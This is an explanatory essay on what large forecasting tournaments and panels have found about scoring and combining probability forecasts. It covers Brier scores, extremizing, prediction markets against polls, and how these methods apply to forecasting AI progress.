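# What large forecasting experiments teach about aggregating judgment on AI progress

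## Which forecasting experiments are these, and how is a forecast scored?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence, usually where there is too little data for a statistical model. A forecasting tournament is an experiment in which organisers ask many people the same questions, wait until the answers are known, and score every forecast. Since 2011 the US intelligence community, universities and non-profits have run such tournaments and panels with thousands of participants. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have competed in them since 2024. Much of the research is about aggregation, or combining many forecasts into one.

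AI is a natural subject for pooled judgment because there is little other evidence to rely on. Past trends are a limited guide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance climbs steadily, and researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. Experts also disagree about the consequences of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The top quarter expected more than half, and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. Across all the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

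The gap is wider on catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with those of the institute's expert panel. Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, while the panel gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Governments and companies cannot wait for the disagreement to end. Anyone who writes safety rules or plans power for data centres is already acting on some forecast, stated or not.

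### The programmes

Before the tournaments of the 2010s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. He reported in 2005 that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) later pointed out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study gave the experts little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and nobody won or lost in public.

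The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set out to measure the best that forecasters could do. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme ran four yearly tournaments from 2011 to 2015, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and chose their own methods. Every day each team sent an independent evaluator one probability for each open question. The intelligence community picked the questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. There were more than 200 in the first two years, and Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues count more than 500 over all four in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*. To test whether a team's methods added anything, the evaluator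 compared its scores with those of the plain average of a control group's forecasts. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, gives the target as an improvement of more than 50% over the state of the art.

The Good Judgment Project led the other four teams by so much that they were dropped from the tournament after the second year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the project from the University of Pennsylvania. They ran experiments within it, randomly assigning forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone, in teams or in a market, so that differences in accuracy could be attributed to the treatment. Each year they also moved the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. IARPA (2017) later released the project's data, which contain millions of individual forecasts.

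George Mason University led the ACE team DAGGRE on a $2.2 million contract (George Mason University, 2011). The team built a combinatorial prediction market, in which people can bet on combinations of events and on whether one event will happen if another does. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that the market ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions at a time and some 300 users a month.

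Its successor, SciCast, moved from world politics to science and technology, where the team expected the combinatorial design to be more useful. MIRI's *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013) reported that any adult in the world could join. SciCast was part of a second IARPA programme, Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), which ran from June 2013 to June 2015. IARPA's summary, *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, reports more than 10,000 participants and more than 700 questions, including the eventual price of Google Glass and the date of the first working graphene nano-antenna.

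IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition then tested whether people and machines forecast better together. It gave human forecasters statistical models to work with and ended in May 2020 after nearly three years of research, according to IARPA's *HFC*.

The later programmes deal more directly with AI:

- **The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT)** ran from June to October 2022 under the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found. Williams, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some of them reaching to 2100, and spent four months trying to change one another's minds, a design that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call a persuasion-forecasting tournament.
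- **Metaculus** is a standing website, not a single experiment. Anyone can forecast there, and it combines the forecasts and uses points and reputation to encourage accuracy, as *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) describes. It also runs Metaculus|parallel tournaments for automated forecasters and for paid professionals, and hides the professionals' answers so that the programs cannot copy them.
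- **ForecastBench**, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models against superforecasters on 1,000 questions that it regularly renews. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, use only questions about events that have not yet happened, because a model may have met the answer to an older question in its training text.
- **The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP)** began in June 2025 and is to continue through 2028. Each month the institute surveys 339 experts from universities, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, on AI's abilities, spread and effects.

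### How a question gets its answer

A forecast like "AI might soon transform science" cannot be scored. Tetlock and colleagues note that listeners take "might happen" to mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster who seems to have been wrong can always reply that the event almost happened or will happen later. To prevent this, a tournament question specifies an event or a quantity, a deadline, and the source that will be used to decide the answer. Settling the question with that source is called resolution.

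Some questions resolve according to a published number. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The answer is the figure published by METR, an organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then tests models on them. For a quantity like this, panelists give three values instead of one probability. They think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second, and a 75% chance of falling below the third.

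*ForecastBench* (2025) automates the whole process, generating some questions from databases such as economic statistics, taking others from prediction markets, and checking for answers every night. Until a market question resolves, it scores the model against the crowd's current forecast, which can be wrong.

Broad ideas take more work to turn into forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because people could still disagree about whether a system meets this definition, the question resolves when more than half of the LEAP panel agrees that one exists. Forecasters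 must therefore predict how the panel will vote as well as how the technology will develop.

An early LEAP result showed why the difference matters. The survey asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote has a much better than 55% chance of winning. The institute rewrote the passage.

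### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once a question has resolved, the commonest way to score a forecast on it is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, and square the difference:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no knowledge.

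The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, an 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 20% probability.

| A forecast of 80% | Event happens | Event does not happen |
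|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 0 to 1 scale | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, 0 to 2 scale | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.22 | −1.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who declares an event certain and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but has a limited effect on an average over many questions. The logarithmic score for the same mistake is minus infinity.

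The middle row of the table can mislead anyone comparing studies, because some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, and an uninformed guess scores 0.5. A Brier score of 0.2 is mediocre on the 0-to-1 scale but good on the 0-to-2 scale, so a score is nearly useless without its scale. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench's results, uses a third scale, a "Brier Index" from 0 to 100%, on which higher is better and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

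Forecasters can change their minds while a question is open, and ACE's measure took account of this. *Crowdsourcing for Intelligence Forecasting* (Twardy, 2012) describes it as a Brier score averaged over time. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A team that said 50% for the first 40 days and 90% for the other 60 scores 0.25 a day, then 0.01 a day, for an average of 0.106. A team that said 90% throughout scores 0.01. The measure rewards being right early, which suits an intelligence agency that wants warning.

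Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so a forecaster who answers only easy ones will score well. To account for this, ACE compared its teams with a control group on the same questions, and ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty.

### Honesty and calibration

Both scores are proper scoring rules. Hanson and colleagues give the formal condition: if a forecaster's real probabilities are *p*, then reporting *p* must give the highest expected score of any report the forecaster could make. For the Brier score, where low is good, the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* expects to score

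*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when *r* = *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Rules that look just as sensible can fail this test. Suppose the organisers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. The forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Everyone who understood the rule would round every forecast to 0% or 100%, and the organisers would no longer learn how confident each forecaster was. Even under a proper rule, which makes honesty best for the expected score, a contestant who cares only about finishing first may still gamble on extreme forecasts.

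Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. Good forecasting also requires discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose 60 of 200 questions come true. A forecaster who gives 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events to expect. Another gives 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 come true, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 come true. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.21, because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

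### Why one question says almost nothing

If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 100% will score better than one who says 80% four times out of five, 0 against 0.04. Over many such questions, the forecaster who says 80% does better, averaging 0.16 against 0.20, but luck can hide that gap for a long time. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.16, so it takes about 64 questions before the average gap of 0.04 is twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Distinguishing the 80% forecaster from one who says 70%, a much more common mistake, takes about 256 questions.

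Real questions provide less evidence than these because their outcomes are correlated. A single war can settle questions about oil, sanctions and a change of president. Daily scoring also adds little evidence, since a question that stays open for 100 days yields 100 scores but only one outcome.

Current tournaments run into the same limit. ForecastBench lists a new model only after 50 days because a reliable estimate of performance needs about that many days of predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025). In the Metaculus tournament for summer 2026, the professionals' lead over the best automated forecasters was so small compared with the variation between questions that luck could easily account for it (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The problem is worst for tournaments about the distant future.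 The XPT asked 172 questions in 2022, and three years later the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* could score only 38 of them, too few to reliably detect even a forecaster who treats 80% likely events as certain.

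## How much accuracy comes from choosing forecasters and combining their forecasts?

The Good Judgment Project's leaders used its experiments to estimate where their winning margin in ACE came from. Tetlock and colleagues credit about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, a short training course, and teams or prediction markets, and another 35% to the formula that combined everyone's forecasts. The estimates for training and teamwork are the firmest because the project randomly assigned people to those conditions. Researchers still dispute how much credit the formula deserves.

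### Who did what

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first tournament, which opened in September 2011 with 2,246 volunteers. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. The project randomly assigned them to twelve conditions, which combined three levels of training with four ways of working.

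Some volunteers received no training. The rest took one of two courses, each lasting about 45 minutes. The probability course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, to average estimates when they could find several, and to watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures and to draw decision trees.

Some people then worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the spread of everyone else's forecasts. Others joined teams of up to 25, whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website, and the rest traded in a prediction market. Team members also got advice on giving constructive criticism, so the measured effect of teamwork includes the effect of that advice.

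For the second tournament, from June 2012 to April 2013, the project kept only the most effective conditions. It also put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, five from each condition, into five teams of 12. These 60 were the first superforecasters. Questions in the first two tournaments stayed open for 102 days on average. Volunteers who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The only rewards for accuracy were a place on a leader board and, for the very best, a place on an elite team.

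### What "60% better" means

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, worked out from the published scores that "X% better" than the control group means a Brier score X% lower. For example, if the control group scores 0.40 on the 0-to-2 scale, a team that is 60% better scores 0.16. The percentage is the same on the 0-to-1 scale.

Kokotajlo also illustrates the improvement with a more intuitive example. Someone who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale. Someone who says 93% every time and is right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, roughly 60% better. The improvement is therefore like going from one miss in five to one in fourteen, with confidence rising accordingly.

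Published margins over the control group vary. Kokotajlo quotes 60% for the first year and 78% for the second, while *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* gives about 70% for the programme as a whole. The year explains part of the difference, and the comparison group may explain another part. Tetlock and colleagues measure their 60% against the plain average of people assigned to work alone without training. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) also shows a second control group, from a weaker or less involved pool of forecasters, and any margin over that group looks larger.

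The separate contributions multiply rather than add, because each is a percentage of the error that remains. Three cuts of 10% followed by one of 35% leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.47 of the original score, an improvement of 53%. This is slightly below the published margin, but an exact match is unlikely because the percentages are rounded and have different baselines.

### Training, teams and the top 2%

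Mellers and colleagues' second-year scores allow a finer comparison. They are averages of individuals' scores on the 0-to-2 scale, before their forecasts were combined, for questions open for at least a month.

| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
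| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle of a question's life, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork lowered the scores of untrained people by 18% (lower scores are better). Compared with untrained people working alone, trained people in teams scored 28% lower and superforecasters scored 51% lower. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone did in the last week.

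Less than an hour of training improved accuracy in all four tournaments. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found gains of 10% to 11% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Some of the first-year gain came from effort, since trained people revised their forecasts more often. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could also tick a box to show which lesson they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes, meaning how often similar events had happened before, scored best. But forecasters chose when to tick the box, so this result, unlike the others, is not supported by random assignment.

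Estimates of the effect of teamwork vary more. Kokotajlo quotes a 23% gain for teams over individuals and a 10% gain for teams over the combined forecast of a crowd. The second is probably smaller because combining many forecasts already cancels much of the random error that teamwork would remove. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that team members' forecasts contained less random error, so averaging them improved accuracy less.

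Superforecasters were chosen for their past accuracy, not at random, and then received an impressive title and 11 accurate teammates. This makes their record harder to interpret. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the label. Superforecasters also put in more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

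Luck can't explain much of the forecasters' record. If the top 2% had just been lucky, almost all of them would have lost that status the next year, but Kokotajlo reports that about 70% kept it from one year to the next. Their elite teams may have helped them do so. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, which is better evidence of lasting skill because most of those people never joined an elite team.

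*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 forecasters and more than 150,000 forecasts, found that accurate people tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) found that the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Anyone recruiting a panel can use the tests before any questions resolve. After that, past accuracy is a more direct guide.

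### Combining the forecasts, step by step

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%. There are several reasonable ways to turn these into one forecast.

The mean is 73%. Averaging is simple and hard to beat, but it tends to give a forecast too close to 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low, so the errors don't cancel and the mean ends up too low.

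The median, or middle forecast, is 70%. The limits of the scale, 0% and 100%, do not distort it as long as people err upwards as often as downwards. But the median discards information, since it would still be 70% if the most confident person had said 99%.

The third method averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The natural logarithms of the three odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. Their average is 1.15, which converts back to a probability of 76%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% no longer fall mostly on one side. But a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so a single one would determine the average regardless of the other forecasts. Satopää and colleagues, who used a closely related scale called the probit, replaced forecasts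 of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.

Recent forecasts can be given more weight than old ones. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day without an update. If the person who said 60% did so two days ago, that forecast has a weight of 0.36, and the log-odds average rises from 76% to 79%.

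Weights can also reflect past accuracy. Satopää and colleagues (2022) started from one minus each person's average Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. Under their rule, a forecaster with an excellent score of 0.10 gets at most 1.2 times the weight of someone who always says 50%. This is a mild adjustment compared with selecting the top 2% of forecasters and having them work together.

The last step is extremizing, which multiplies the combined log-odds by a factor *a*. For a combined probability *p*, this is the same as calculating

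extremized forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a higher factor moves it away from 50%, and a lower one moves it toward 50%. With a factor of 1.5, the unweighted average of 76% becomes 85%.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score (0 to 1) if the event happens | Brier score (0 to 1) if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
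| Mean | 73% | 0.071 | 0.538 |
| Log-odds average | 76% | 0.058 | 0.577 |
| Log-odds average, extremized by 1.5 | 85% | 0.023 | 0.720 |

Extremizing the forecast from 76% to 85% improves the score by 0.035 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.143, about four times as much, if it does not. Extremizing therefore improves the expected score only if events like this one happen more than about 80% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 76% of the time, as the plain average implies, extremizing makes the score worse on average.

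Ungar and colleagues compared these steps on the first year's data. Extremizing helped most, and giving more weight to people with high test scores helped least. Averaging the forecasts and then extremizing the result worked much better than extremizing each forecast before averaging. Baron and colleagues suggest this is because extremizing individual forecasts also exaggerates those on the wrong side of 50%.

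The formula the project settled on used all of these ideas. According to Mellers and colleagues (2019), it averaged log-odds, gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people who had been accurate or had worked harder, and extremized the result by a factor estimated from the data. They report that it beat the alternatives in each of the four years.

### Why it matters whether forecasters know the same things

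A crowd's combined forecast can need to be made more confident even when its members are overconfident, as individuals mildly were in the project's own data. Baron and colleagues explain that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information, but the group may hold much of what each member is missing.

Suppose three analysts each start at 50% on whether a minister will resign. Each then learns something the others don't know, and each discovery alone justifies raising the forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the three discoveries are independent, someone who knew all three would multiply the odds to get 343 to 27, or 93%. But the mean, median and log-odds average of the three forecasts are all 70%. Extremizing that average by a factor of 3, which means tripling its log-odds, gives 93%.

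Now suppose all three analysts read the same newspaper article. They have only one piece of evidence between them, so 70% is the right answer and extremizing to 93% is a mistake. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to extremize requires knowing how the forecasters got their information.

Baron and colleagues' data fit this account. They found the factor that gave the best Brier score across 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year. For the median, which the ends of the scale do not distort, the best factor was 1.78 among people who rated themselves relatively expert and 2.34 among the rest, so those who thought they knew less had shifted their forecasts further toward 50%. The mean needs correcting for both this shift and the distortion from the ends of the scale, and its best factors were 2.43 for the relative experts and 3.08 for the rest.

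Extremizing the mean lowered the Brier score by 21% for the self-rated experts and 29% for the others. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Baron and colleagues chose each extremizing factor to fit the same questions they used to score it. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most harm on questions like that, but leaving out one question could not account for gains this large.

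Satopää and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of shared information more directly. They assembled crowds of ten from the project's data, mixing teammates and people who had worked alone in varying proportions. They compared simple averages with a formula that extremizes based on how much separate information the forecasters seem to have. The formula did best among people who had worked alone. When nearly everyone came from one team, it did worse than the simple probit average, because teammates had already pooled what they knew and their remaining disagreements were mostly noise.

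Teamwork and extremizing are therefore partly substitutes, so an organiser who already uses one should expect less benefit from adding the other. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a shorter summary by a group that studies how AI may develop, reports that the formula helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters little. In the second year, one superforecaster using their own judgment beat it.

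The usual formula can also give the wrong answer because it pushes forecasts away from 50% whatever the question. Suppose that a type of event happens 10% of the time, and that three people with separate evidence each raise their forecast from 10% to 30%. Multiplying the evidence as before gives the right combined answer, about 86%, but extremizing by 1.5 lowers 30% to 22%. The formula should push forecasts away from what everyone believed before seeing their separate evidence. Satopää and colleagues' formula allows for this, but they used 50% because the project had not routinely asked forecasters for that starting probability.

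### The later doubt

AI Impacts reports that an unnamed expert thought the success of extremizing in the tournaments had been a fluke. The argument is that extremizing should usually bring small gains and occasionally large losses, so it can look better than it is over a short run of questions.

The worked example shows that the worry is reasonable. If 76% is exactly right, a forecast of 85% still beats a forecast of 76% on about three questions in four, and its average score is only 0.008 worse per question. Detecting that difference would take around 370 independent questions, and ACE asked between 100 and 150 a year.

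However, a larger factor is much easier to test. Extremizing by 2.5, which is closer to what Baron and colleagues found best for the mean, turns 76% into 95%. If that were unjustified, about 85 independent questions would be enough to show it. A fluke would also have had to recur in four successive tournaments with different questions. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though it could easily have inflated the estimate of the best factor.

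Other researchers have studied how to choose that factor. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) argue that a formula with a single adjustable number is fairly safe from overfitting, which means tuning a formula to accidents in past data. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a later discussion of their work, the real forecasts did not follow the statistical pattern they had assumed, yet the formula still beat the mean and the median. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* is more sceptical, arguing that even one adjustable number lets researchers search for a flattering result. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

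Added confidence can make forecasts less accurate when a surprise occurs. One first-year question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with past frequency, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

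### How far this carries over to AI

The Good Judgment Project's results come from questions about world politics and economics that mostly resolved within months. In the first two years, the longest stayed open for 418 days. Many of the important questions about AI concern 2030 or 2040. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and the ACE data don't test whether training, teams or a better formula would have prevented that.

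There is some reason to expect forecasting skill to transfer to questions about AI. AI Impacts points out that people who did well on one region, question format or time span tended to do well on others. But all of those questions came from the same tournaments, and comparison classes, the most successful lesson in the training, are easier to find for elections than for new technologies. The case for transfer is strongest for AI questions that resemble ACE's, such as whether a model will pass a given benchmark score by the end of the year. Transfer to those questions alone could be useful, because the project's superforecasters were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. AI Impacts notes that this would give much more warning of an important AI milestone.

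Choosing forecasters and tuning formulas both require resolved questions. The project could identify its top 2% after one season because 85 questions had closed. Like the XPT, a panel that asks mostly about 2040 will wait years for such a record. A standing system for forecasting AI progress could ask many short-range questions, partly to build that record sooner. It should also use those questions to estimate its own extremizing factor rather than borrow one from geopolitics. People who follow AI often read the same papers, benchmark results and published forecasts, and the more information forecasters share, the smaller the right factor will be.

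The formula is most dangerous when applied to rare catastrophes. Kokotajlo notes that the ACE questions were meant to have reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, so the project's results provide little evidence about very small probabilities. Extremizing a 2% estimate by a factor of 1.5 turns it into 0.3%. On a question about human extinction, that would cut the stated risk to about a seventh based on results from another subject. No series of resolved questions exists to test whether the cut was justified.

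## Do prediction markets combine judgment better than polls?

In a prediction poll, someone has to choose the weights and the extremizing factor. A prediction market leaves both to its traders, who buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that expects to profit by buying, and buying pushes the price up. Confident traders can bet more, and traders who have been right before have more to bet with. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock describes the theory that markets should "always win" because they are the most efficient way to pool what a crowd knows.

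### Order books and market makers

In the older kind of market, traders deal with one another in what economists call a continuous double auction, the system stock exchanges use. If one person offers to buy at 40 cents and another offers to sell at 55 cents, no trade happens until someone accepts an offer. The waiting offers make up the order book. The market's forecast is the price of the last trade, which may be weeks old if few people are trading.

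*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) describes the thin-market problem, in which trades are hard to arrange because two people must want opposite sides of the same question at about the same time. Leaving an offer open is risky because the news may change, and whoever then accepts the offer is likely to know something that the person who made it does not. Traders therefore gather around a few popular questions. In the extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it. Nobody will trade with that person, so the price never reflects the information.

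Hanson's solution is a market maker, a program that will always trade, using a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Anyone can move the current probability from *p* to *x*. When the question resolves, that person's points change by

*b* ln(*x*/*p*) if the event happens

*b* ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not

where *b* is a number that the operator chooses. This is *b* times the difference between the trader's logarithmic score and that of the person before them. Suppose that *b* is 100 and a trader moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The trader gains 100 ln(1.2) = 18 points if the event happens and loses 22 if it doesn't, because 100 ln(0.8) = −22.

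The rule rewards honesty for the same reason as the logarithmic score. Traders can't change the previous person's score, so they do best by maximising their own. A trader who believes 70% expects to gain 8.2 points by moving the price from 50% to 70%, 6.1 by moving it to 60% and 5.4 by moving it to 80%.

The operator pays for this service, but its loss is limited. If a second trader moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and the event happens, that trader gains 41 points and the two traders together gain 59. One person moving it straight from 0.5 to 0.9 would also have gained 59, because each trader's starting point cancels the previous trader's finishing point. Only the first and last probabilities affect the total, so the operator of a question that starts at 50% can lose at most 100 ln(2) = 69 points, however many people trade. On a question that starts at 10%, the operator could lose up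 to 230 points if the event happens but only 11 if it doesn't. If 10% was a fair starting estimate, the expected loss is at most 33 points, which is Hanson's general limit of *b* times the entropy, or uncertainty, of the starting probabilities.

A larger *b* makes the price harder to move and raises the operator's possible loss. The Good Judgment Project set *b* at 250 for its play-money markets, where buying 100 shares moved the price on a new question from 50% to about 60%.

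### Markets against polls

The project ran its first large comparison in the second and third years of ACE. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports that the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events in either a market with an order book or prediction polls, where they gave probabilities alone or in teams. In both years the market was more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But team polls beat the market when the project's formula combined their forecasts.

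The psychologist Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the experiment, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls had 10% to 20% less error than markets. He suggested this was partly because the poll formula could identify skilled forecasters after about twenty questions and use how often people updated their forecasts, while a market gives skilled people more influence only after they have made money. He also suggested that markets do worse because they rely on traders to bet more when they know more than others, and people are bad at judging this. Poll forecasters who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who did not.

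*Research summary prediction polling* points out that some of the polls' advantage may have come from teamwork, because the market traders worked alone. It adds that the traders had no real money at stake. The gain from teamwork, about 10% over a combined crowd, could explain a good part of the gap.

The polls' lead over the markets was largest at the start of long-running questions. Traders have little reason to tie up money for months when another question will pay out next week, and in a market that uses an order book, their absence discourages others from trading.

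The next experiment tested whether a market maker would help. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, report that in the third year the project randomly assigned 664 people to a market with an order book and 679 to one with a market maker that used Hanson's rule. Both groups could trade on the same 147 questions and were about equally active. A typical question attracted 80 traders in the order-book market and 74 in the market-maker one.

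The market with an order book scored 0.245 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, and the one with a market maker scored 0.211, which is 14% better. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The effect is small by the usual standard, at about an eighth of the typical spread in scores between questions (Cohen's *d* = 0.12). But polls had beaten the order book by about the same percentage, so much of their earlier advantage may have come from being compared with a weaker kind of market.

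The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, as Hanson had predicted. That evidence is weaker, because traders chose their own questions and the correlation between activity and the gap was only 0.17. The gap shrank from about 0.04 when a question opened to about 0.01 just before it resolved, which also fits the theory.

### Elite and ordinary crowds

In the fourth year, Atanasov and colleagues compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters, in markets with a market maker and in team polls. These are the scores of the combined forecasts on 136 questions, again on the 0-to-2 scale:

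| Crowd | Market | Team poll with formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Accuracy depended more on who was forecasting than on whether they used a market or a poll. Superforecasters scored 20% better than ordinary forecasters in markets and 23% better in polls (*d* = 0.16 and 0.15). Polls scored 6% better than markets with ordinary crowds and 10% better with superforecasters (*d* = 0.04 and 0.06). Atanasov and colleagues call the two systems tied because the polls' average lead of 0.015 was only one and a half times its standard error. The data would also fit a lead of about 0.035 for polls, so the result is weak evidence that the systems are equal.

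The formula extremized the poll forecasts but not the market prices. Extremizing the prices in the superforecasters' market by a factor of 1.32, which had worked best on the previous year's market prices, lowered the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161 and closed part of the remaining gap. Market prices can therefore be too cautious, as averaged forecasts are, and an organiser can correct them by extremizing them.

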